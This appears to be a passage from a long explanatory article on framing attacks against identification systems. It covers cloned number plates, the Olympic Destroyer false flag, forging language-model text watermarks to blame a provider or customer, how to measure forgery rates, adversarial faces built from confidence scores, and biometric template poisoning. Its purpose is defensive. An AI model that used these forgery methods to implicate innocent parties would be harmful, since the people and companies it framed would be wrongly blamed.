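# Framing attacks on automated identification systems, and how to design attribution that resists them

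## What a framing attack is, and how it differs from evading identification

An identification system is software that links an image, a text or an action to a person, a company, an AI model or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf). Police use such systems to identify people by their faces, car parks use them to bill drivers, and AI companies use them to check whether a text came from their model. An attribution is the resulting claim that a given party made some content or performed some action. A framing attack is a deliberate attempt to make an identification system name an innocent party, while an evasion attack is an attempt to stop it from naming the party responsible. The two often occur together, for example in attacks on systems that read number plates.

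### Cloned number plates

British traffic cameras read a car's number plate, and the authorities send any penalty to the registered keeper. If a driver copies another car's plate, the penalty goes to that car's keeper instead. According to Avon and Somerset Police's advice page *Report vehicle cloning*, criminals often copy the plates of a vehicle that looks like theirs, and the victim usually finds out only when fines start arriving in the post.

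*I got £8,500 in Ulez fines* (2026), published by the number-plate trade body BNMA, reproduces a letter from one such victim. The driver had received 77 penalty notices for London's low-emission zone but had never driven the car in London. The clone was the same make, model and colour. Transport for London rejected the driver's appeal, and bailiffs had written to say they were coming.

Motorists made 11,394 reports of cloning to the UK's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in 2025, up from 7,377 in 2020, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (2026). Some of these reports may not involve cloning. In The Sentinel's *Car cloning of plates 'is on the rise'* (2025), a transport minister described the agency's figures as reports about vehicle use that people "do not recognise or accept responsibility for", which could also include clerical mistakes and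 drivers who don't want to pay.

A driver who clones a number plate mostly wants to avoid the bill. The UK government's press release *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* (September 2026) lists cloned plates next to "ghost plates", which carry a transparent film that hides the registration from cameras. A ghost plate only evades identification, while a cloned plate also gets someone else identified. The framing is deliberate, in that the cloner knowingly shows the camera another car's registration, but it is a by-product of evasion, and any similar-looking car would do. In a murder case recounted in the Daily Mail's *The number plate cloning crimewave you can't avoid* (2026), the killers ran a man down in a car with cloned plates, and a detective said they had meant to conceal their identities. Police found a stash of other cloned plates in the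 boot, which suggests the killers didn't much care whose identity they used.

### Olympic Destroyer

The second case looks more like framing for its own sake. On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer temporarily paralysed IT systems before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The security company Kaspersky ran a sample through its in-house similarity system. According to the company's account, quoted by Security Affairs, the sample was a 100% match with earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and had no overlap with any other file known to Kaspersky, clean or malicious.

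The match rested on a "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's software-building tools write into a finished program to list which tools produced which parts. Two programs with identical headers probably came from the same source. Kaspersky's analysts explained on Securelist, the company's research site, why they didn't believe the match. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s, but the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist then and contained start-up code that only the 2010 version of the toolset produces. The analysts concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus sample. They also found a second version of the malware, apparently compiled shortly after the attack, whose header did fit its contents. They guessed that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header.

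The UK and US governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), officials said a GRU unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers, and they rated the attribution to that unit as almost certain, meaning 95% or higher. The release gives no technical evidence, so outside readers have to take that number largely on trust. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announces charges against six officers, which remain accusations, and does not mention the disguise.

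The motive is less settled than the forgery. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes the planted evidence as a way of knocking investigators off the trail, which would make it evasion again, with Lazarus in the role of the unlucky car owner. SecurityWeek raised two other possibilities: revenge, because Lazarus had earlier tried to pin one of its own campaigns on Russian actors, or practice at deception. Whichever it was, the attackers picked a particular culprit and planted the clue where only a specialist would look. A random victim would not have served. In that sense naming Lazarus was an aim of the work, whatever further purpose lay behind it. (Lazarus was "innocent" only of this attack. A framer does well to pick someone whom investigators already suspect of such things.)

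### Accidents, and two different error rates

Automated systems also name innocent people by accident. The consumer group Which? reports in its podcast episode *The big ANPR glitch and why license plate cameras get it wrong* that the industry advertises 97% accuracy for plate-reading cameras, and that the remaining 3% produces misreadings every day. It also describes a man who ran up parking charges because a car park's camera recorded his car as he drove past on the lane to his holiday cottage. The camera had read his plate correctly, and the error was inferring that he had parked.

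The false-positive rate is how often a system reports a match for an innocent party when nobody is attacking it. A tester can measure it by running the system on ordinary innocent inputs and counting the wrong matches. The forgery rate is how often a deliberate attempt to produce a false match succeeds, for an attacker with a specified level of access. Without that specification, a forgery rate is close to meaningless, because an attacker who has seen only the system's public output may fail nearly always, while one who has stolen its keys may never fail.

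A low false-positive rate is not evidence of a low forgery rate. Even if a camera reads every license plate correctly, the owner of a cloned plate will still be billed. Kaspersky's fingerprint had matched nothing outside Lazarus in the company's whole collection, which is about as good a result as a test on unattacked files can give, but the match was fake. If anything, the fingerprint's rarity made it worth copying.

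Even a system built to resist forgery can accept forgeries far more often than it produces accidental matches. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tested a hidden mark for AI-generated images at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The detector still accepted up to 1.8% of one type of forgery from an attacker who had a marked image and a copy of the image model. That is up to 18,000 times the false-positive rate, though it is a good result by the standards of the field.

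### Four kinds of evidence

How hard framing is depends on what the system treats as evidence.

The first kind of evidence is resemblance. Face recognition software reduces a face to a list of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar numbers. Image-matching software often uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing one pixel of an image gives it an entirely different cryptographic hash, which is useful for showing that nobody has altered the file. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar-looking images, so a resized copy still matches. Kaspersky's comparison of malware was also resemblance evidence. A framer has to imitate the victim's face, picture or code closely enough that the software scores the two as similar, though a person may see no likeness.

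Hidden keyed signals, or watermarks, depend on a key, a long random number that the owner keeps secret. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the most studied design for text. At each step, the software uses the key and the last few words to sort the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and it nudges the model towards green. The detector uses the same key to count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words by chance. Gloaguen and colleagues set the threshold at four standard deviations above chance, which here means 129 green words, and unmarked text reaches it roughly three times in 100,000. This false-positive rate assumes that the writer doesn't know which words are green. A framer must steal the key, learn enough about the signal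 from marked samples to imitate it, or reuse content that already carries it. Researchers have shown that all three can work. Many of their papers call the result spoofing, though watermark forgery is a plainer name.

A credential is data that an agent or person presents to show who they are or what they may do. A number plate is a weak credential because anyone who sees it can copy it. A digital signature is much stronger. Only the signer's private key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A framer can't imitate the signature, so they have to steal the private key, trick its holder into signing something, or get whoever issues credentials to issue one in the victim's name.

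The last kind is records of events, such as server logs, camera timestamps, and lists of which account did what. The framer has to corrupt the record, either by altering entries or by getting the system to record a false one through its normal process. Cloning a license plate is an example of the second method. The camera logs the plate number correctly, but the entry points to the wrong car, and protecting the log afterwards would not fix that.

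Non-frameability means that nobody, including the system's operator, can produce valid evidence against an honest party. Green-and-red watermarks lack this property because anyone who can run the detector holds the key and could use it to watermark their own text. A signature scheme comes closer because a court can check a signature without being able to forge one. However, an operator who generated the users' private keys and kept copies could still sign in any user's name.

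### Why resisting evasion doesn't stop framing

Making a detector harder to evade often makes it easier to use for framing. Every detector accepts some range of inputs as a match, and a designer who worries about evasion widens that range so that a cropped photograph or a lightly reworded essay still matches its source. The wider range also accepts a framer's edits. Gloaguen and colleagues describe "piggyback" forgery, in which the attacker changes a few words in a text that the model wrote. The watermark survives because its designers built it to survive edits, so the detector still attributes the text to the model, even though the attacker may have written the words that cause the scandal.

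In the green-and-red scheme, the same trade-off applies to the number of preceding words that determine which words are green. A higher number makes the pattern harder to learn from samples, so forgeries succeed less often. It also makes the mark more fragile, because changing one word reshuffles the colours for every later word that depends on it. Gloaguen and colleagues note that designing schemes specifically to resist forgery has meant giving up other useful properties, which has kept these schemes out of practical use.

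Digital signatures give strong protection against framing but very little against evasion. Changing one byte of a signed file invalidates the signature, so an attacker can't alter the file and still pass it off as the signer's. But a person who doesn't want the file traced can delete the signature.

Number plates show how a defence against evasion can fail to prevent framing. The measures that the UK government announced in September 2026 included a trial of goggles that detect plates made unreadable to cameras. The goggles should help against these "ghost plates", but they won't detect cloned plates, which cameras can read normally. Drivers who can no longer hide their plates might copy another car's instead.

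The trade-off is most severe where a system checks only whether a match is close enough and can be adjusted only by moving the threshold. A second, different kind of check can help. Wang and colleagues designed an image watermark that stores a compact description of the picture inside the hidden signal. Blurring the picture doesn't change its subject, so the description still fits, but it doesn't fit if someone moves the signal onto a different picture. In their tests the scheme kept the robustness of the watermarks it builds on. However, the detector rejects some genuine images because they have been processed so heavily that it can't verify the description. Kaspersky's analysts did a similar check by hand when they examined whether the header fitted the rest of the file. A second check doesn't help when the framer has prepared for it, as the London driver found when the clone turned out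 to be the same make, model and colour.

### Who gets framed, and who claims to have been

The most obvious victims are people, such as the owner of a cloned plate or someone whose face matches a forged image. (Police have also arrested innocent people after face matches that involved no forgery.) Companies can be victims too. If an attacker puts an AI provider's watermark on abusive text, the provider gets blamed for something its model never wrote, and the model gets a reputation for producing such text. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that when a watermark carries a customer's identifier, a forger can incriminate that particular customer. An AI agent is a victim when someone else acts under its credentials, and this also harms whoever the agent works for. Wang and colleagues add that a forger can put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph to make it look machine-made, so the photographer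 can no longer use it as evidence.

That last case is close to a second harm, which arises once people know that forgery is possible. A guilty party can then say "I was framed" and be believed, or at least not be refuted. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it exists even if no one has forged anything. A provider whose model did write the abusive text can point to published attacks on its watermark, and a hacking group can point to Olympic Destroyer. A measured forgery rate is useful here too, because "someone could have faked this" is a much weaker excuse when faking it would have required a stolen key.

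People who handle cloning reports already face both harms. Accepting every claim would let drivers escape any fine by making one, but demanding proof ends up sending bailiffs to people who have never driven in London. Avon and Somerset Police warn that a false report of cloning may lead to charges of perverting the course of justice. They also put a marker on the reported registration in a national database. Officers anywhere in the UK may then stop a car with that registration, which may well be the victim's, until police are confident that the clone is off the road.

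## Calculating what a match proves when matches can be forged

Suppose an AI company's detector reports that an abusive text carries the watermark of one particular customer, who denies writing it. The detector's false-positive rate is one in a million, but that rate covers only accidental matches. How much the match proves also depends on the exact claim it is meant to support and on how easily someone else could have produced the match.

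### Writing down the claim

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), a guide for expert witnesses in England and Wales, sorts the questions in a case into levels. Source-level questions ask whether a trace came from a given physical or digital source. Activity-level questions ask what somebody did, and offence-level questions concern criminal liability. A fourth level applies only to DNA. Experts should make clear which level their findings address, and the guide suggests they may also want to list the levels they haven't addressed.

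Identification systems mostly produce source-level findings, while accusations are mostly about activity.

| Match | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid digital signature | Someone used this private key on this file | Who had the key, and whether they knew what they were signing |
| Watermark in a text | The text contains the pattern that this key produces | Whether the model wrote all the words, or someone imitated the pattern |
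| Face match | The face in the picture resembles a stored photograph | Whether the picture is genuine, and when and where someone took it |
| Log entry | The system recorded an action under this account | Who was using the account |

Even a correct source-level match can implicate the wrong person. In *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, Kaye (2025) describes a homeless man whose DNA was found on the fingernails of a murdered multi-millionaire. His lawyer established that he had been in hospital at the time of the murder. Police and prosecutors concluded that his DNA had probably been carried to the scene by paramedics, who had treated him three hours before they attended the victim.

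The wording of the claim also determines what counts as a forgery. A thief's signature with a stolen private key supports a true claim that someone used the key, but it is a false match if the claim is that the key's owner signed. An accuser who goes from the first claim to the second has to count key theft among the possible explanations.

### The likelihood ratio

A match supports a claim if the match is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly the match supports the claim.

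Take the claim that the customer wrote the abusive text. If it is true, the detector reports a match with probability d, its detection rate. If it is false, there are two ways to get a match. Perhaps nobody tried to frame the customer and the detector made a mistake. Writing a for the chance that somebody did try to frame this customer, and f for the false-positive rate, the probability of that is (1 − a)·f. Or somebody tried and succeeded, which has probability a·s, where s is the forgery rate. Since a is usually small, 1 − a is close to 1 and can be dropped:

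likelihood ratio ≈ d / (f + a·s)

The ratio measures only the strength of the match. To say how probable the claim is, one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that the customer wrote the text given everything except the match. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, used a similar formula to model DNA and shoeprint evidence. Their numerator is 1, because they assume that a guilty person's sample always matches, and their denominator adds the probabilities of a frame-up, a coincidental match and a laboratory error. They treat the frame-up as a single probability. Splitting it into a and s is useful for automated systems because a laboratory can measure s by attacking the system, but not a.

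However small f becomes, the ratio can't exceed d / (a·s). The detection rate, d, matters much less. A detector that misses half of all genuine cases (d = 0.5) only halves the ratio.

### A worked example

Say the detection rate is 0.99 and the false-positive rate is one in a million. Before the test, the company had no more reason to suspect this customer than any of about 10,000 others, so the prior odds are about 1 in 10,000.

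If framing is impossible, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.000001, or 990,000. Multiplying by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 99 to 1, a probability of 99%.

Now suppose there is a 0.2% chance that someone tried to frame this customer (a = 0.002), and that half of such attempts succeed (s = 0.5). The denominator grows from 0.000001 to 0.001001, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 989. The posterior odds are then about 0.099 to 1, a probability of 9%.

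Counting cases makes the drop easier to see. If the company runs the same test on 1,000 customers who wrote the text in question and 10 million who did not, the odds stay at 1 in 10,000. The detector correctly flags 990 of the guilty customers and accidentally matches 10 of the innocent ones. Framers target 20,000 innocent customers and succeed with 10,000. Of the 11,000 total matches, 990 are correct.

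A lower false-positive rate would hardly help. If the company's engineers eliminated accidental matches, they would remove 10 of the 10,010 false ones, and the probability would stay at 9%. If the false-positive rate rose a hundredfold, there would be 1,000 accidental matches and the probability would fall to about 8%. Halving the forgery rate, however, would remove 5,000 false matches and raise the probability to about 17%.

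A published rate of one in a million also needs support of its own. To show by testing alone that a rate is no higher than that, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about three million innocent inputs without a single match. Designers of watermarks usually calculate the rate from theory instead, which is reasonable as long as the theory's assumptions hold. (In face searches the size of the gallery matters too, since each stored face is another chance of an accidental match.)

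### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy, which statisticians call the transposed conditional, is to treat the probability of a match given innocence as the probability of innocence given a match. If innocent parties match only once in a million times, the fallacy is to conclude that this party has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In the example, that chance is actually 1% with no framing and 91% with it.

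Lawyers and judges make this mistake regularly. Kaye quotes a 2014 federal appeals court opinion that referred to a "1–in–7.663 quadrillion chance that it came from someone else". *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010) concerned a trial in which a DNA analyst, prompted by the prosecutor, turned a random-match probability of one in three million into a tiny probability that the DNA was not the defendant's. The US Supreme Court called this kind of inference "faulty reasoning", but the prisoner still lost because federal courts have only limited powers to review state convictions.

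Thompson and Newman tested how common the error is among ordinary people. They gave 541 online participants a hypothetical sexual-assault case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence, then asked which statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Nearly two thirds accepted at least one statement that made the transposition error. Nearly half accepted the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy that a match has little value because plenty of other people would match too. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

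When the expert stated a likelihood ratio, 86% of participants made the transposition error, compared with 26% when he said only that the evidence gave "moderate" or "very strong" support. But the verbal wording made participants less sensitive to the strength of shoeprint evidence, and those who heard it were no more likely to convict when that evidence was very strong than when it was moderate.

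Their participants also judged a frame-up slightly less likely when the matching profile was rarer, which has no logical basis. They did so even though the expert had conceded under cross-examination that his figures covered only coincidence, not laboratory error or planted evidence. If jurors make this mistake after an explicit warning, the customers of a detection company, who may get no warning, will probably make it too.

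The Forensic Science Regulator recommends that experts include a standard passage in their reports. In it, they explain that they have compared how probable the findings are under each side's account, and that this comparison doesn't show which account is more likely to be true. A detector's report could include the same passage, with a sentence on whether the comparison accounts for possible forgery.

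### The chance that someone tried

The value of *a* is a judgement about the case and can't be taken from a benchmark. A vendor who omits *a* has in effect set it to zero, which is usually a worse judgement than an estimate based on the case.

The value of *a* should be the probability that someone tried to frame this party, given that the party is innocent. In that case somebody else wrote the abusive text and has a motive for getting another person blamed, so the general frequency of framing is probably too low an estimate. If the real author would accept any of 10,000 victims and frames only one, *a* is at most 1 in 10,000 for each of them. A value of 0.002 is twenty times higher and would suit a customer whom someone had a reason to single out.

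A usual suspect like the Lazarus hacking group is also a good target for framing, so the same facts can raise both a and the prior odds. If both rise tenfold in the example, the prior odds to 1 in 1,000 and a to 2%, the probability that the suspect is responsible given the match is still 9%.

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about whether a tiny match probability means anything once framing is possible. In *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, a talk to speaker-recognition researchers, Balding (2010) made the radical claim that the chance of tampering producing a match is almost always greater than the chance of a coincidental match, so the chance of coincidence is arguably always irrelevant. He gave no data to support the comparison. Kaye reports the usual reply, that the match probability still addresses a relevant alternative (someone else who happens to match) even though it doesn't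 cover every alternative. American courts have sided with this reply. They have refused to replace match probabilities with a combined figure that includes the risk of laboratory error, and they generally haven't required a separate error rate either.

The rejoinder is right that f is worth knowing, because if f were one in a hundred, the match would be weak evidence even without a framer. But when a·s is a thousand times larger than f, as in the example, f alone makes the match look much stronger than it is.

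Balding also thought that jurors, and not the forensic scientist, should combine the chance of error with the match probability, and that the scientist should supply information such as the results of blind trials. The same division suits automated systems well. The people who built or tested the detector can report d, f and s. Whoever decides the case knows about motives and alibis, and should choose the prior odds and a, preferably as a range. The table shows how much the choice of a matters when d, f and the prior odds are the same as in the example.

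| Chance of a framing attempt (a) | Forgery rate 50% | Forgery rate 5.8% | Forgery rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 9% | 46% | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.4% | 3% | 66% |

If the forgery rate is 0.1%, people who disagree about whether a is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 500 will still reach much the same conclusion, but if it is 50%, they can't settle the case without settling the value of a. The best reason to build systems that resist forgery may therefore be that they make a, which can't be measured, matter less.

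### Measuring the forgery rate

A tester has to start by writing down what the attacker has. The main possibilities are:

- Samples, such as marked texts, signed files or photographs of the victim. Any customer of a text generator can collect marked texts.
- A similar model, either a copy of the generator or a home-made imitation of the detector, on which the attacker can rehearse.
- Queries to the real detector, so that the attacker can submit an attempt and see whether it passes. A company that opens its detector to the public gives this to everyone.
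- The secret key, through theft or because the attacker works for the company.

An attacker may have any combination of these. Someone with unlimited queries may have no model to rehearse on.

The attacker in the test should also know how the defence works. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) examines software that identifies which of 12 image generators produced a picture of a face, using the faint statistical traces that each generator leaves. One existing detector, a neural network whose design is public, named the right generator for 98.38% of unaltered images. But when attackers who knew the detector made small changes to the pixels, 99.28% of their attempts to make it name a chosen innocent generator succeeded.

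SPRINT, a system for attributing images to the generators that made them, keeps part of its test secret. A secret key selects a few pixel positions for each generator, and the verifier trains a separate program on that generator's images to predict the values there. The verifier then attributes an image to the generator whose program makes the smallest error. Attackers who knew the method but had to guess the key succeeded in 0.10% of forgery attempts, and SPRINT's accuracy on unaltered images was 99.17%.

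The two detectors look almost equally good on unaltered images, but the formula shows that a match from SPRINT is much stronger evidence when framing is possible. An error on an unaltered image always names one of the 11 wrong generators, so the average chance of naming any particular wrong one is about 0.15% for the public detector and 0.075% for SPRINT. If nobody is framing anyone, the likelihood ratios are roughly 670 for the public detector and 1,310 for SPRINT. If there is a 10% chance that someone tried to frame the generator in question, the ratios fall to roughly 10 and 1,160.

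Yao and Juarez report the rate of successful removal (0.54% for SPRINT and 100% for the public detector) alongside the forgery rate. Every forgery test should do this, because a detector that never reports a match would have a forgery rate of zero. Tests should also report the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since changing the threshold changes all three rates. In this experiment, removal was also a kind of framing, because the software had to attribute every image to one of the 12 generators and would attribute an image to an innocent one if it missed the true source.

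For text, a tester should also record the quality of the forged text. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that which attack on text watermarks appears strongest depends on the required text quality and the access the attacker is assumed to have.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester makes 50 forgery attempts and all of them fail. The true forgery rate may still be above zero. If it is s, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − s)⁵⁰. That probability stays above 5% until s reaches about 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates higher than that.

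In the worked example, a forgery rate of 5.8% gives about 1,160 successful forgeries among the 10 million innocent customers, in addition to the 10 accidental matches. A match then has about a 46% chance of being correct. This figure is pessimistic because the true forgery rate may be far lower, but 50 failed attempts are too few to show that. An accused customer could fairly argue that, as far as the test shows, the match may be more likely wrong than right.

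If all n attempts fail, that rules out a success rate above about 3/n. Kaye gives the equivalent figure for laboratory errors, where a lab that makes no errors in 100 tests could still have an error rate of almost 3%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest forgery rate still allowed | Probability from a match at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 46% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 62% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 93% |

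These figures assume that a = 0.002 and that the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts on one victim with one key are closer to a single test repeated, because they can't reveal a weakness in another key. A tester should vary the keys and the victims. Yao and Juarez attacked up to 100 correctly attributed images from each generator, which spreads the attempts over 12 sources but allows only a loose bound for each.

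Since a is the chance that someone tried to frame the victim at all, s has to be the success rate of the whole effort, including every retry that the system permits. A framer who can query the detector may make 100 forgeries, check each one and publish only the one that passes. If each forgery has an independent 1% chance of passing, the framer succeeds 63% of the time.

Testing more attempts by the same attacker doesn't measure how often a different one would succeed. The 0.10% result for SPRINT applies to attackers who never queried the deployed detector and didn't have the key. Yao and Juarez exclude key theft from their claims, and in their tests the protection fell sharply once they had leaked a substantial part of the secret to the attacker.

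Each type of attacker can have a separate term in the denominator, with its own a and its own s. In the earlier example, a match gives 97% when the forgery rate for outsiders is 0.1%. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone stole the key to frame this customer, and a thief always succeeds, then the 10 million innocent customers include 10 accidental matches, 20 forgeries by outsiders and 100 by key thieves, and a match gives 88%. At that point, another thousand failed forgery attempts by outsiders would waste the tester's time, and the company would do better to look at who can get at the key.

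## Checking face matches and image-hash matches

Face recognition and image hashing both rely on resemblance, so a framer needs only a picture whose face embedding or hash is close enough to a stored one to match, and doesn't have to steal a key.

### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture, lines it up using landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and uses a neural network to turn it into a vector, a list of often 512 numbers. Researchers call this vector an embedding, or a template once a system has stored it for later comparison. Engineers train the network until pictures of the same person give vectors that point in similar directions and pictures of different people don't. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

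The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the similarity exceeds it. A higher threshold reduces false matches but rejects the right person more often. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) estimated, for four openly available networks, the threshold at which only one in a million comparisons between different people would pass. The thresholds were between 0.52 and 0.55, which correspond to angles of 56 to 59 degrees. The system has to accept angles this wide because photographs of one person vary with age, lighting and pose, but this means pictures that look nothing like that person can also match.

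Commercial services usually return a confidence score instead of the similarity itself. Amazon's Rekognition scores matches from 0 to 100 using an unpublished formula. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement.

Face recognition software can be used in two ways. In verification, someone claims an identity, for example by presenting a passport, and the software compares their face with one stored face. In identification, nobody has claimed an identity, and the software searches a gallery of stored faces. Vendors usually quote the false-positive rate for a single comparison, called the false match rate, but a search makes many comparisons, and each can produce a false match. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of ten million faces gives about ten false matches, even if the person in the picture isn't in the gallery.

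| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

These figures assume that any two people are equally likely to match, but relatives, for example, are more likely to match than strangers. If the software shows only the closest candidate, the investigator never learns that nine other people also passed the threshold. A search result should therefore state the size of the gallery and the number of candidates above the threshold.

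### Faces made to match someone else

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that changed how a face-recognition network classified the wearer (*Accessorize to a Crime*). They had full knowledge of the network's internal workings. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich 88% of the time, and a woman passed for a male colleague equally often, but another man passed for the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time. The networks distinguished among only 10 or 143 people. The work is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed that such attacks could work on a real face in front of a real camera.

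Visible patterns attract attention, but cameras also record infrared light, which people can't see. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Kansas used glasses with a small infrared laser. All 15 of their test attackers could pass for at least one person in a database of 1,000. Passing for a particular person was much harder. When the attackers simply worked through 190 laser settings, none of them could pass for two of the five randomly chosen targets. The paper gives 80% success within eight seconds as an example of what is possible when full knowledge of the network, the face database and the camera is used to work out which attacker suits which target. The wearer also has to be 20 to 60 cm from the camera, so the attack might work at an unattended gate but not in front of a street camera.

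Attacks on commercial services need far less inside knowledge because attackers can use the confidence scores. Each score shows roughly how close the target's hidden vector is to that of a picture the attacker has, and enough scores reveal roughly where the target's vector lies. The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) needed scores for only 100 pictures. In the best test, nearly 94% of the resulting faces passed as the target at Amazon's default threshold, although each showed a person of the opposite sex. At the law-enforcement threshold of 99, success fell to at most 14% in the main tests and at most 41% on a separate set of celebrity photographs.

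A year later, the high threshold no longer gave much protection. In their 2026 attack, Kim and colleagues also used 100 scores, and between 92.8% and 96.9% of their faces passed at a threshold of 99, depending on the set of photographs. The earlier attack they built on had succeeded at most 0.33% of the time on the same version of the service. They also attacked three of the open networks without using the networks' internal details. At thresholds that allow one accidental match in a million, the forgery rate was between 33% and 89%, at least 300,000 times the false-positive rate.

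The 2026 results are for digital images sent straight to the software. Nobody printed the faces or presented them to a camera, and either step could spoil the effect. The 2025 team did test live systems, but used artificial faces only as profile pictures. They uploaded these to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, then took the apps' live face checks with their own faces. The apps gave the profiles verification badges, and the person pictured could be of a different sex from the person who took the check.

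It isn't clear how much these attacks help a framer. Someone who has a good photograph of the victim can submit it and lie about where it came from, and the software will correctly identify the victim. An artificial face is more useful to an attacker who has access to match scores but no photograph, or who wants a picture that humans will take for somebody else. The 2026 faces don't look like their targets, even though some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person, so they suit systems in which no human looks at the pictures.

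An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers and knows nothing about the victim does much worse. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial faces that each match unusually many people. The attacker pays up to $100 for queries to the commercial service that the target system runs on. Within 30 tries, these faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as ordinary ones. If an ordinary face has a one in 100,000 chance per try, the attacker's total chance of success over 30 tries is still less than 0.3%.

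Some privacy tools could frame people as a side effect. *Flux-Guard* (2026) presents software that alters a photograph so that face recognition matches it to another identity, and it treats a higher match score for that identity as a better result. If the identity belongs to a real person, the photograph could be wrongly attributed to them, much as a cloned number plate points to the owner of another car.

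None of these studies cites a case in which an adversarial face misled the police. Sharif and colleagues describe only a hypothetical attacker who makes surveillance systems in distant places all "detect" her at once. The arrests of Osorio, Lipps and Dillon after face matches appear to have been ordinary mistakes.

### Poisoning the stored template

A framer can also change the stored template that the system compares a face with. Many devices update their templates as the owner ages or grows a beard. Apple's Face ID, for instance, may add a new sample after a successful unlock, or after a failed attempt if the correct passcode follows promptly.

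*Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, studies an attacker who uses these updates to pull the template gradually towards his own face. He needs repeated access to the camera and one photograph of the owner. When he also knew which network the system used, the attack worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert a sample. Without that knowledge, it worked in about 15%. Afterwards the attacker can log in without a disguise, and nothing seems wrong because the owner can still log in too. The paper is about gaining access, not framing, but the system would record each of the attacker's visits as the owner's.

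The researchers also built a detector that looks for updates pushing a template steadily in one direction, because genuine changes in appearance push it in various directions. It caught over 99% of attacks after two inserted samples. However, when they tuned it so that both error rates were equal, it missed 7% to 14% of malicious updates and rejected the same share of genuine ones. Asking for a PIN or password before each update, as Microsoft's Windows Hello does, is simpler but less convenient, and it won't stop a partner or colleague who knows the PIN. An operator can also keep the original template and rerun any disputed match against it.

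### Checks on a face match

A liveness check tests whether the camera is seeing a real person rather than a printed photograph or a screen. It blocks the easiest forgeries, and it would probably make the 2026 attack much harder to carry out in person. But it protects only one of the two pictures being compared. On the dating apps, a live person was present and the profile picture was forged. To rule that out, an operator has to control how both pictures are taken, for example by photographing people at enrolment instead of accepting uploads. Staff at the camera can ask people to remove their glasses, which deals with both the printed frames and the laser. None of these measures is possible when police start from a picture they were sent or a still from a shop's camera.

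Hiding the confidence scores removes the information that the strongest attacks use. Kim and colleagues point out that insiders, such as the service's developers, could still see the scores. The 2025 paper warns that returning only "accept" or "reject" may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. It suggests adding noise to the scores instead, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

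A second algorithm helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but face networks tend to arrange faces in similar ways, and many of these attacks depend on that. In one test by Kim and colleagues, faces made without querying Amazon's service still passed its default threshold between 22% and 63% of the time, though in another test almost none did. A network trained in an unusual way may be a better choice. In 2026, a network built to work at stricter thresholds cut the forgery rate to 0.13%, but the attackers hadn't adapted their method to it. A second algorithm also does little to catch an accidental match between two people who look alike.

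Human comparison has roughly the opposite strengths. A person who compares one of the 2026 faces with the target's photograph should see that they differ. A wrong match from a large gallery is much harder to spot, because the reviewer sees only the faces that the software picked as most similar among millions. Reviewers should make their own judgement before they see the score, because seeing a score of 99 can lead them to find a resemblance. If the framer used a genuine photograph of the victim, a careful reviewer will correctly confirm that the face is the victim's.

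### Matching pictures against a list of illegal images

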